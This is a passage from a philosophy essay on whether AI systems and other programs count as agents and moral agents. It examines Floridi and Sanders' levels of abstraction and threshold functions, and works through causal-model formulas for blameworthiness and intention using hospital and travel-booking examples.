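Engineers can often find an agent's memory by reading the code. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs without running them, describes a language-model agent that searches the web and can hand over to another that sends email. One line of code attaches a stored session that both agents can use, and another line requires approval for every email. Someone who saw only the emails might not know about the session or the approval requirement.

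Without a memory, the program would not be adaptable for Priya either. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) disabled memory and sent each request in a new session to keep its trials independent. Under those conditions, a complaint made in March could not affect the program's behavior in May. A language model's adaptability at the user's level therefore depends on the program around it as well as on the model.

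This complicates an argument by Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They adopt the three criteria but deny that current AI systems meet them, partly because language models can't learn from experience in real time. This is true of the weights but not of Priya's program as she observes it, since her complaint in March changed what it did in May. The engineer could agree with them, but by the engineer's standard Menace doesn't learn either. Formosa and colleagues contrast AI with a bacterium that continuously adjusts to its surroundings, but a molecule-by-molecule description of the bacterium might also show fixed rules acting on a changing state. A memory file doesn't answer their separate objection that designers set an AI system's objectives in advance.

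### The objection from full description

It seems strange that Priya's program could stop being an agent because she opened its memory file, when nothing about the program had changed. A company could also control whether its product is an agent by hiding or publishing the code.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a human travel clerk, Marek, also books a direct train in May because of the complaint in March. If, in a complete description of his brain and body, fixed laws led from one state to the next, then his memory of the complaint would be part of his state and his rules would never have changed. At that level, he would not be adaptable and so would not be an agent. Laws that involve chance would not change this conclusion, because Menace draws its beads at random and still fails the test at the full-system level.

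Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since they never claimed that anything is an agent independently of a level. Their model also remains neutral, because Marek and the program are both agents at the level of everyday observation, and neither is under a complete description. Comparing them at different levels would be unfair, though people can easily do so in practice because a program is easier to inspect than a person. If we describe each as fully as we can, Marek remains an agent only because we know less about him.

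### Ranking levels by purpose

Floridi and Sanders deny that anyone can make anything an agent, or stop it being one, by choosing a convenient level of abstraction. They argue that people can compare levels and judge them against a purpose. Someone ordering wine, for example, needs to know the maker, vintage and price, so a level that records only acidity and bouquet is no use to them. Floridi and Sanders also suggest ranking the resulting models by qualities such as informativeness, coherence, elegance and explanatory power.

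Choosing the level according to the purpose works well for Menace, and it keeps the choice from being arbitrary. An opponent who wants to know whether his winning trick will keep working needs to look at the tournament, since a single game isn't enough to go on, but he doesn't need to count the beads in 300 boxes. Someone who suspects that the operator has dropped a bead does need to look in the boxes.

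The qualities on the list can conflict, though. If informativeness mattered most, we would choose Menace's full-system level over its tournament level, because the full-system level includes everything in the tournament level and more. Menace would then never be an agent, and neither would Marek if the complete description of him is right. Explanatory power might favour the tournament level, but only once we know what we want to explain.

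Priya wants to know whether complaining is worth the trouble, so she needs a level of abstraction at which her program adapts. The engineer wants to know why it once booked a train to Leicester, so he needs to look at the full system. Floridi and Sanders can say that both are right, each at the appropriate level. But if Priya asks for a refund and the company replies that an independent agent made the booking, the two sides have an interest in choosing different levels. The rule of choosing the level that suits the purpose doesn't specify whose purpose counts. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status, and that whether something is given that status can depend on the observer and the social or legal setting. They warn that persuading the public that AI models have agency can shift blame away from the developers.

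Lucas argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction. If he is right, Floridi and Sanders can still rank levels by purpose, since nobody thinks the wine buyer's list is natural. But they can no longer support a claim of agency by appealing to "natural" levels at which something is an agent, as they do for software that learns a user's voice. *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) raises the more basic question of how to specify a level.

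### Keeping adaptability at lower levels

Floridi and Sanders could avoid some of these difficulties by changing their verdict on the full system. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, they link levels into a "gradient of abstraction" and require lower-level descriptions to be consistent with higher-level ones. If the lower level only adds observables, the constraints from the higher level still hold.

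Menace's full-system level includes the observables of the tournament and adds the boxes and instructions. So it should still be true at that level that Menace's earlier games have changed how it responds to the same board. The change is real even though the bead counts explain it. On this view, Menace is adaptable at both levels, Priya's program is still an agent after she reads its memory file, and Marek remains adaptable however completely we describe him.

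They come close to this view when they say that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if an agent's transition rules are a visible part of its internal state. That is hard to reconcile with their verdict on Menace, whose chances of making each move depend on the visible contents of the boxes.

The change would make adaptability easier to achieve. A door hinge that stiffens with use also responds differently to the same push because of earlier pushes. This hinge would not be an agent, because it doesn't move without a push, but one with a motor and a timer might be. To exclude the motorized hinge, we would have to say which changes count as learning.

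According to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, someone always has to make a choice of this kind. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and adaptation in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a frame of reference:

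- We can draw the boundary of a person with a stick around the person alone or around both.
- Whether an action originates in a system depends on which variables we put into our model of causes.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the relation between input and output does.

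The point about goals has a mathematical counterpart in attempts to infer from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice then does equally well. To infer anything more informative, researchers have to add a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simple explanations.

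Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several boundaries are possible. There may still be a good reason to prefer one. Priya's complaint changed her program if we draw the program's boundary to include the memory file, but not if we draw it around the weights alone, because the file then belongs to the environment. Anyone who wants to know whether complaining works has a reason to include the file. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a guide. Using that guide would bring them close to Floridi and Sanders's appeal to purpose, and they would face the same difficulty when purposes conflict.

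### Behaviour and inner workings

Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at Tübingen, thinks people attribute agency to AI too casually. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), he separates the problem of action, which is whether a system did something or something merely happened to it, from the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem of action, because they started with healthy adults, whose agenthood nobody doubted. Wong argues that with machines, we have to settle agenthood first.

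Wong describes two approaches to identifying agents. In the behavioural approach, an investigator looks for behaviour that makes sense only if the system is an agent, as a field biologist might with a new species. In the architectural approach, the investigator looks for the inner organisation that makes action possible, as a physiologist would. Wong considers neither sufficient alone. People who rely on behaviour attribute agency too readily. In 1944, for example, Heider and Simmel found that people saw agents in moving geometric figures. People who study architecture tend to treat humans and animals as the standard, and may miss agents built differently.

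Wong's test case is ChatGPT. He cites a 2024 experiment in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. He remained unconvinced, partly because ChatGPT did poorly on reasoning puzzles such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. That evidence is dated, since it concerns models available by the end of 2024, and Wong expected further developments on these tests. His other reason is that nobody properly understands how such a model's training produces its abilities, which does not depend on a particular score.

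Floridi and Sanders's test is largely behavioural, and a variation on Menace shows why Wong wants more than behavioural evidence. A machine could play badly in its first game and better in each later one because its builder fixed every improvement in a timetable. Wins and losses would have no effect on it, but someone who watched only one tournament could easily mistake it for Menace. Opening both machines would show that results change Menace's boxes, whereas the other machine only follows its timetable. Looking inside can therefore confirm that a system learns, as well as show that one doesn't. But by Floridi and Sanders's test, neither machine is adaptable at the full-system level, even though that is the level at which we can tell them apart.

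### The octopus's tentacle

Even if everyone agreed on a level, the three criteria might still count too many things as agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacle meets all three. Three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle is interactive because it responds to touch and chemicals. It is autonomous because it can move without instructions from the brain. When an octopus fetches food, for example, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. Figà-Talamanca also counts the tentacle as adaptive because it probably stores movement patterns acquired through experience.

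Yet he thinks the tentacle is not an agent. When an attached tentacle grasps food and bends towards the mouth, we can say it is fetching. If a severed tentacle made exactly the same movement, nothing would make it fetching rather than inspecting or twitching. The movement has a purpose only as part of what the octopus is doing. He says the tentacle lacks functional unity, meaning that it can't both generate goals and pursue them. He thinks the same is true of AI systems. A self-driving car's program may change the route, but in his view it is driving only because a person has decided to go somewhere.

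The claim that the tentacle is adaptive is the weakest part of the argument. Bending at a different point for a different piece of food is a change of state, but Floridi and Sanders require a change of rules. The evidence for a change of rules is the stored patterns of movement, and Figà-Talamanca says only that the octopus most likely acquired them through experience. Even if biologists confirmed that it did, Floridi and Sanders could accept that the tentacle is an agent at a level of abstraction that includes only the tentacle, and that the octopus is an agent at another. They already treat a company as an agent without denying that its employees are agents too.

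Figà-Talamanca considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He replies that we can recognise a sailor's steering as intentional even in isolation, whereas a compass needle's movement has a purpose only for its user. Priya's program is somewhere between the two. Searching for a direct train to Leeds looks purposeful even to someone who has never heard of Priya, but she supplied the destination. Marek would book the same train because she gave him the same destination, but he also has goals that no customer gave him. The three criteria don't capture this difference because none of them concerns goals. Floridi and Sanders say they could add goal-directed behaviour as a criterion and artificial agents would still pass, but Figà-Talamanca requires an agent to generate its goals as well as pursue them. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial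 Agency*, treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and as one of several dimensions for comparing systems.

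## What makes an agent a moral agent

At the level of everyday observation, Priya's travel program and the clerk Marek are both agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil.

An earthquake can do great damage but isn't a moral agent, because it fails the three criteria for being an agent at all. The definition of a moral agent uses the word "moral", so it needs a separate account of good and evil. Floridi and Sanders had earlier defined evil as severe and unnecessary damage to a moral patient, which gives them such an account. This definition of a moral agent doesn't mention intentions, and they leave open whether we should evaluate an agent by its intentions, its principles or the results of its actions.

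### The hospital case

Floridi and Sanders imagine someone watching a hospital through a security camera and seeing two entities, H and W. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the room's temperature on their own initiative, and change their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. H then kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One of them is a human and the other is an artificial agent. Floridi and Sanders ask whether you can tell which is which, and if you can't, they expect you to agree that both are moral agents.

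An observer can tell H and W apart, since one killed and the other cured. A longer recording would probably also show that only one of them stops to eat, but that has no bearing on moral agency. The case requires only that the observer sees no difference that matters to moral agency. Floridi and Sanders partly guarantee this by asking us to assume that H and W could have acted differently and that both revised their behaviour along the way, which the camera might not show.

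Their argument seems to have four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. We can judge whether something is a moral agent only at some level of abstraction.
2. The right level includes only what we can observe.
3. At that level, H and W do not differ in kind.
4. If two things do not differ in kind at the right level, either both are moral agents or neither is.

It follows that either both H and W are moral agents or neither is. One of them is human, and humans are the standard example of moral agents, so both H and W are moral agents.

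This argument is useful only for persuading people who doubt the criterion. Anyone who accepts the criterion would already count H and W as moral agents, even if one were a machine, because both are agents that have caused good or evil. The argument's premises therefore need support that doesn't depend on the criterion.

### Whether the choice of level assumes the conclusion

Floridi and Sanders support the first premise with the example of Alan Turing. He chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent, which let him avoid defining intelligence in general. Everyday classification often depends on the setting too. A botanist can correctly call a tomato a berry, and a cook can correctly call it a vegetable.

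But the deputy deciding whether a vegetable tax applies to tomatoes can't accept both answers, and neither can anyone deciding how to treat H. According to *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026), Johnson and Miller objected to the choice of level in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). They argued that ethics already has its own level, with its own concepts and standards. If Floridi and Sanders pick another level without an independent reason, and then find that machines qualify as moral agents at that level, they have assumed what they set out to prove.

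Floridi and Sanders give one independent condition: humans must count as moral agents at the right level of abstraction. But many levels meet this condition. For example, if we added "can give reasons for what it did" to the list of observables, adult humans would still qualify, but some programs that now qualify would not. Lucas concludes in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* that the level used in the hospital case is too artificial and simple to be a natural characterisation of morality.

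Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi moves from "this is a moral agent at a certain level" to "this really is a moral agent". They say that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not make it a conscious being with a mind. Floridi can agree about the car, because he doesn't claim that moral agents need to be conscious. He also denies that anything is a moral agent independently of a level, so "really" adds nothing for him. But then his conclusion that machines should count as moral agents is also relative to a level, and someone working at another level can accept it and still exclude machines.

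### What the observer is allowed to see

The second premise is meant to avoid speculation. Floridi and Sanders want to base the analysis on what we can observe from outside, because we have no guaranteed access to what goes on inside another agent. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reply that something can matter even when it is hard to detect. For example, nobody directly feels another person's pain, yet pain matters a great deal in moral judgement.

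It is also unclear who the observer is. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* separates the user's view of a program from the designer's. Its example is an artificial agent controlled by a table that nothing can modify. A user might mistake this agent for a person, but the designer, who can see the table, would not.

If the second premise covers everything anyone can observe, it covers the table, and the third premise is false for this agent. If it covers only what the camera shows, the third premise may be true, but we need a reason to ignore evidence that anyone could get by opening a cabinet. Because the code is hidden, a patient might not be able to tell H from W, but a hospital investigating a death would ask to see the code.

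### Whether things we cannot tell apart are alike

Suppose a nurse finds two unlabelled vials of clear liquid, one containing morphine and the other salt water, and can't tell which is which by looking. This shows only that looking isn't enough to identify the contents, not that both vials contain morphine or that neither does.

The fourth premise needs an assumption that rules out this possibility. Let *o*(*x*) stand for what the level records about the kind of thing *x* is, such as whether it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and whether it can cause good or evil. Let *m*(*x*) stand for whether *x* is a moral agent. We can get from *o*(H) = *o*(W) to *m*(H) = *m*(W) if moral agency depends on nothing except what the level records, that is, if there is some rule *f* such that

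*m*(*x*) = *f*(*o*(*x*))

Some properties do work like this. A chess rating depends only on results, so two players with the same results against the same opponents deserve the same rating, even if one is a program. Floridi and Sanders compare moral standards for artificial agents to the chess rating system. Their argument succeeds if moral agency is like a chess rating, but fails if it is more like the contents of a vial, as people who think a moral agent needs a mind will say it is.

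This makes the charge of assuming the conclusion more precise. Anyone who calls the level in the hospital case the right one accepts the formula above with a particular short list of observables in *o*. A person who doubts that machines can be moral agents has no reason to accept that list, and the example of H and W doesn't provide a reason, because it was built from the list.

A weaker version of the argument survives. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* considers an android that behaves exactly like a person, and rejects the idea that we should take an "objective" attitude to it, treating it as something to manage rather than someone to deal with. It argues that whatever makes us think we are responsible agents is equally true of the android.

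If behaviour is our only evidence that other people are moral agents, we should be equally confident about anything that behaves the same way. But we usually have other evidence too. I know what it is like to decide something, and I know that other humans have brains and childhoods much like mine. If the observer found H on the staff list and W on an equipment invoice, she would learn something new about them even though the recording was the same. Whether that should change her mind depends on what moral agency requires. Still, if she treats H and W differently, we can fairly ask her to name the difference and explain why it matters.

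### The objection that machines have no goals

Goals are an obvious candidate for that difference. According to this objection, H and W seem alike only because the level leaves out goals, which the human has and the machine lacks.

Floridi and Sanders reply that they could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the level, as AI researchers often do. Suppose W tries a second drug when the first fails, and stops treatment once the patient recovers. That is goal-directed behaviour whether W is a doctor or a program. H could pass the same test, so the test wouldn't show which of them was human. Floridi and Sanders leave goals out because they also want to analyse groups and institutions, where many small actions can add up to a good or bad result that nobody aimed at.

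The reply is convincing if having a goal just means behaving in a goal-directed way, but the objector may mean something more demanding. The hospital might assign both a nurse and a program the goal of keeping patients alive. The nurse also has her own reasons for taking the job, and she could refuse if her manager told her to discharge a patient who was still in danger. Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents can upgrade their goal-directed behaviour, but getting better at pursuing a goal is different from deciding whether to pursue it.

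We could add an observable for whether an agent can reject a goal that someone else has assigned. Many programs would fail this stronger condition, but one that refused to discharge the patient might pass, so it wouldn't exclude machines as such. But it would distinguish the nurse from a program that always accepts the goals it is given, which Floridi and Sanders's version doesn't do.

They also answer separate objections based on intentional states, freedom and responsibility. Even if all these answers succeed, they eliminate only the differences already listed. Someone could propose another, such as the ability to explain an action to the person it harmed.

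### Whether the criterion admits too much

The criterion is very broad because it requires only that an agent's actions can cause good or harm. A program that plays noughts and crosses in a waiting room can calm a frightened child or distract a nurse at a bad moment. Almost any agent can do some good or harm in the right circumstances, so almost any agent counts as a moral agent. The word "moral" then describes the possible effects of an agent's actions much more than the agent itself.

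Floridi and Sanders accept much of this. They count a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent, although the search is only a game to the dog. They say that the criterion doesn't include everything, because most things, such as a magnetic knife strip on a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. This defense is weaker if Figà-Talamanca is right that a severed octopus tentacle passes the test for agency.

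Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think the criterion requires too little for moral agency. They point out that a program that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients can have serious moral effects without understanding justice or harm. They distinguish behaviour, which can have any cause, from action, which comes from an agent's mental states. In their view, the three criteria describe how a system functions but leave out the mental states that would make its behaviour an action.

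They would instead say that such systems have a moral role. Their examples are a device that prompts drivers to fasten their seat belts and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending. Both improve outcomes, but neither is a moral agent in the strict sense. Brey's idea of "moral factors" is similar, and he doubts that even future robots capable of moral deliberation would meet all the requirements for full moral agency.

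Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri note that the stricter account also usually excludes infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease, because they can't reason about right and wrong. But a machine with the right mental capacities would qualify, so the account, like Floridi's 1999 class of moral agents, is neutral in form between humans and machines.

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides agree that a lending program can cause unfair refusals, and Floridi doesn't think the program understands what it is doing. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and shapes outcomes without understanding or intention. But Floridi and Sanders also say that the program itself can be morally good or evil, and they give a formula for deciding which.

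### Threshold functions

A threshold function takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value, often a number. People agree in advance on a limit for that number, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if the number never exceeds the tolerance, and evil if some action raises it above that limit. Floridi and Sanders apply the idea to several of their earlier examples.

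| Agent | What the threshold function measures | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Futuristic hospital thermostat | The distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being | A maximum distance |
| Mail filter | The percentage of messages it misfiles | A maximum percentage |
| Menace, as part of a commercial game | The number of games it plays before it stops losing | A maximum number of games |
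| Organisation | Values such as honesty and equal opportunity | Not expressed as a number |

The strangest case is Menace, a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Floridi and Sanders imagine that a company sells a game with Menace as the computer's player, and that customers will lose interest if they can beat it too easily. Under their formula, Menace behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable learning period. They admit that the example is contrived. It is hard to believe that matchboxes could become evil by playing badly, and the formula does not distinguish a moral failure from a product that disappoints its customers.

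The mail filter is more natural. Suppose Owen's filter may misfile at most 1% of his messages, either by hiding something he wanted or by letting through spam. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of messages received by time *t*, and *w*(*t*) the number misfiled. The threshold function is

*f*(*t*) = 100 × *w*(*t*) / *n*(*t*)

and the filter is good if *f*(*t*) ≤ 1 at every time *t*.

Suppose the filter misfiles 30 of the first 1,000 messages, learns from Owen's corrections, and misfiles only 20 of the next 9,000. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, well within the tolerance. But its error rate over the first 1,000 messages was 3%, so by the definition the filter isn't good. A filter that misfiled its first message would have an error rate of 100% at that point. We could fix this by ignoring a learning period, as Floridi and Sanders do for Menace, or by counting only the latest 1,000 messages.

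Treating every error alike causes a similar problem. Out of 1,000 messages, one filter hides eight letters from the hospital about Owen's operation, and another lets through 12 advertisements. Their error rates are 0.8% and 1.2%, so the function classes the first filter as good and the second as evil. If we instead count each hidden letter as ten errors and each advertisement as half an error, the rates become 8% and 0.6%, and the verdicts are reversed. This is more sensible, but only because we weighted the errors using our own judgment that missing an operation is worse than seeing an advertisement.

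*Artificial Evil* treated a filter's action as bad if it misfiled any message. Floridi and Sanders later preferred a percentage because the filter keeps adapting. A filter can therefore do several bad things and still be a good agent. That seems right for people as well, since we don't usually call a nurse evil because of one mistake in a 30-year career. But the function has to allow for occasional mistakes, as a percentage does. If it measured each action separately, a single violation would make her evil.

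### Who sets the tolerance

Owen can use mathematics to check whether his filter has exceeded the 1% limit, but not to justify choosing 1% over 5%. Floridi and Sanders say that humans set the tolerance by ethical judgement. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough. If a hospital's managers agreed to accept ten avoidable deaths a year to save money, a program that caused nine would be within the tolerance, but we would hardly call it morally good.

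A threshold function is therefore a way to apply a moral standard that people have already chosen. This is useful, just as a speedometer helps drivers keep to a speed limit even though it can't be used to set one. But people must answer the most difficult moral questions, such as which errors matter and how many are too many, before the calculation starts.

Setting the tolerance also reveals a difference between humans and machines that the hospital case leaves out. We measure both H and W, and at that level they are interchangeable. They are less so when someone has to set the tolerance, because Floridi and Sanders give that job to humans. We could ask a program to choose the limit by surveying patients, but someone would first have to decide which patients to ask and how to weigh their answers. An individual nurse doesn't set her hospital's limits either, but she can argue that they are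 wrong, and the people who set them may have reason to listen.

### Whether human conduct fits the formula

Floridi and Sanders are less confident about applying threshold functions to people than to software. They think we can specify all of a program's observables mathematically, at least in principle, but nobody knows whether this is possible for humans. Followers of Thomas Hobbes expect science eventually to describe a person as a transition system with known states and rules, while their critics think no such description could ever be complete. Floridi and Sanders suggest that moral thresholds for humans are probably only partly measurable, and that people usually settle them by consensus.

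Floridi and Sanders are more optimistic about written codes of conduct. The 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, contains 16 guidelines for ethical behaviour. They think 15 of these make sense for artificial agents, and have doubts only about the duty to improve public understanding of computing. But a guideline can make sense for both humans and machines without giving us anything to calculate. For example, one guideline is to be honest, and it is not obvious what number would measure the honesty of a nurse or a program.

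The doubt about measuring people creates a problem for the hospital case. At the level used there, H and W have the same observables, so any threshold function that works for one also works for the other. Human conduct becomes harder to measure only if we add things this level leaves out, such as what the nurse was trying to do or what she owed the patient. If those things matter morally, H and W looking alike without them is weak evidence that they have the same moral standing.

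Floridi and Sanders could answer that the simple level is enough to identify a moral agent, and that we need a richer one only to judge how good or bad the agent is. That would fit the criterion, which requires only that an agent can cause good or evil. But it would mean that a nurse and a program can both be moral agents even if there is no single formula for judging them both.

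## Blame and intention in causal models

A threshold function compares what an agent does with a limit people have set. It leaves out what the agent believed and what else it could have done, which we usually want to know before blaming someone. Causation researchers have included both in equations meant to work for any agent with options, beliefs and preferences.

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has to choose between two drugs for a patient with a dangerous infection. Drug A kills 20 per cent of patients in this condition and drug B kills 5 per cent. Drug B is more trouble, because Ruth would have to fetch it from another floor and check on the patient every ten minutes. She gives drug A, and the patient dies.

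### A causal model of the choice

A causal model consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Two variables are enough for Ruth's choice. Let *X* be the drug she gives, and let *D* be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she lives. The result also depends on background facts that the model doesn't explain. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> be 1 if drug A would kill this patient and 0 if it wouldn't, and define *u*<sub>B</sub> in the same way for drug B. The equation for *D* is then

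*D* = *u*<sub>A</sub> if *X* = A, and *D* = *u*<sub>B</sub> if *X* = B

To find out what would have happened if Ruth had given drug B, we set *X* to B, leave the background facts alone and solve for *D* again. If *u*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *u*<sub>B</sub> = 0, *D* changes from 1 to 0, so the patient would have lived. The equation works in only one direction, so resuscitating the patient would change *D* but not which drug Ruth gave.

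An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give an example in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his and broken it instead. Defining a cause as anything without which the outcome would not have happened would therefore exclude Suzy's throw. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, which lets us hold some facts fixed while we change others. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and suppose that Suzy didn't either, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

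### Degree of blameworthiness

Ruth didn't know in advance whether drug A would kill this patient. To account for such uncertainty, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness relative to the agent's epistemic state, which consists of the situations the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility function that assigns a number to each complete outcome according to how much the agent wants it.

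Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a*′ an alternative and φ the bad outcome. Write Pr([*a*]φ) for the probability that φ happens if the agent does *a*. The extra risk from choosing *a* over *a*′ is

δ = max(0, Pr([*a*]φ) − Pr([*a*′]φ))

For Ruth, δ = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The formula also has to allow for the cost of the alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. Let *c*(*a*) be the expected cost of *a* to the agent, in units of utility. The cost may be time, effort, distress or danger. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ, relative to *a*′, is

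*db*<sub>N</sub>(*a*, *a*′, φ) = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

*N* is a number that the modeller chooses. It has to be greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost reduces the blame. If drug B costs Ruth 2 units more than drug A and *N* is 10, her blameworthiness relative to giving drug B is

0.15 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12

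With *N* = 100 it would be 0.147.

When there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the degrees calculated relative to each one. Suppose a drug C carries a risk of only 1 per cent but costs Ruth 9 units more than drug A. Relative to drug C, her blameworthiness is 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019, so her overall blameworthiness is still 0.12. The alternative that matters most would have removed a lot of risk at a moderate cost, and it need not be the safest.

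The degree would also be 0.12 if the patient had survived, because the formula uses only what Ruth could expect before she acted. Whether she caused a death is a separate matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people make a similar distinction. People judge how wrong an action was largely by the agent's state of mind, but when they judge punishment, they also consider what the agent caused.

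The degree of blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy (degree 1) for the one death if the alternative is no more burdensome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that other people might say "responsible" here, since few of us would blame a person for saving five lives.

### What the agent intended

Two agents can choose the same drug for different reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and they use this assumption to infer its intentions. They count an action as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better.

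Suppose Ruth assigns −10 to the patient's death and −2 to the extra trouble of fetching drug B and watching the patient. Her expected utility is 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for drug A and 0.05 × (−10) − 2 = −2.5 for drug B, so under the model she intended to give drug A. If she had assigned −14 to the death, drug B would have had the higher expected utility. The model therefore implies that she gives the death less than about 13 units of weight, compared with 2 for the extra trouble. That is a terrible conclusion to draw about a nurse, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that she weighed the options at all, which she may not have done at the end of a double shift.

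To find out which results an agent was aiming at, we imagine that it could have them without performing the action. Let *O* be a set of outcome variables, and let *REF*(*a*) be a set of alternatives chosen for comparison. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if some set *O*′ that includes *O* satisfies

*EU*(*a*) ≤ max *EU*(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as *a* would leave it)

and no smaller part of *O*′ does. *EU* is expected utility, and the maximum is over the alternatives in *REF*(*a*). In other words, once the variables in *O*′ have the values that *a* would give them, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*.

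In Ruth's case, the only alternative is drug B. If she could give it without the extra trouble, its expected utility would rise from −2.5 to −0.5, and she would choose it over drug A. She therefore intended to save herself trouble. If drug B instead kept the extra trouble but left the patient's fate as drug A would, its expected utility would be −2 − 2 = −4. She would still choose drug A, so she did not intend to affect whether the patient died.

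Suppose another nurse, Victor, wants the patient dead and assigns +10 to her death. Drug A is worth 2 to him and drug B −1.5. Fixing only the trouble raises drug B's value to 0.5, and fixing only the patient's fate raises it to 0, so he still prefers drug A. When we fix both, drug B is also worth 2, and he no longer has a reason to prefer drug A. He therefore intended to affect both.

An agent may also hope to affect a result and fail. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die on the table. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it intends to affect the relevant variables, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible outcome of those variables to be better. By this definition, Victor intended the patient's death.

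But his blameworthiness is 0.12, the same as Ruth's, because the risks and costs are the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report intention and blameworthiness separately because they don't know how the two should combine. They require intention for praise, so an agent that cannot intend anything could be blameworthy but never praiseworthy.

Their definition of intention also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the same person intends to kill him.

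### Conditions for responsibility

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether an agent is responsible for something that has already happened. According to Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- the person's conduct came from an appropriately autonomous choice;
- it was a causal factor in the outcome;
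- the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the trunk, so each helped cause the rescue.

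To make the third condition precise, the 2009 draft defines an action's avoidance potential as the number of feasible combinations of other people's actions in which the agent's action would not help to cause the outcome. A later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, restates the idea in terms of probability, so that the agent should choose the action least likely to be a cause. Only "eligible" alternatives count, meaning those that we could reasonably demand of someone. A driver who gives up his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it, because nobody could demand that he risk his life.

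In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the trouble of fetching drug B reduces Ruth's blameworthiness from 0.15 to 0.12. For Braham and van Hees, by contrast, fetching it is either a reasonable demand or not, and if it is, the trouble does not reduce her blameworthiness.

Braham and van Hees's first condition is demanding. They assume that agents plan and respond to reasons, and *Voids or Fragmentation* adds that the required autonomy usually includes being able to tell right from wrong. They assume that their agents meet this condition. The definition doesn't mention humans, but under it a program without these abilities would never be responsible for anything.

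In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Sander Beckers (2023) wants a definition of moral responsibility that applies to existing AI systems and that they can use in their own decisions, so he uses a minimal notion of agency. He says an AI system has control over an action if the action results from the correct operation of its program. A dosing program that misplaces a decimal point would presumably have control if somebody wrote the rule wrongly, since it ran exactly as written, but not if the error came from a faulty memory chip.

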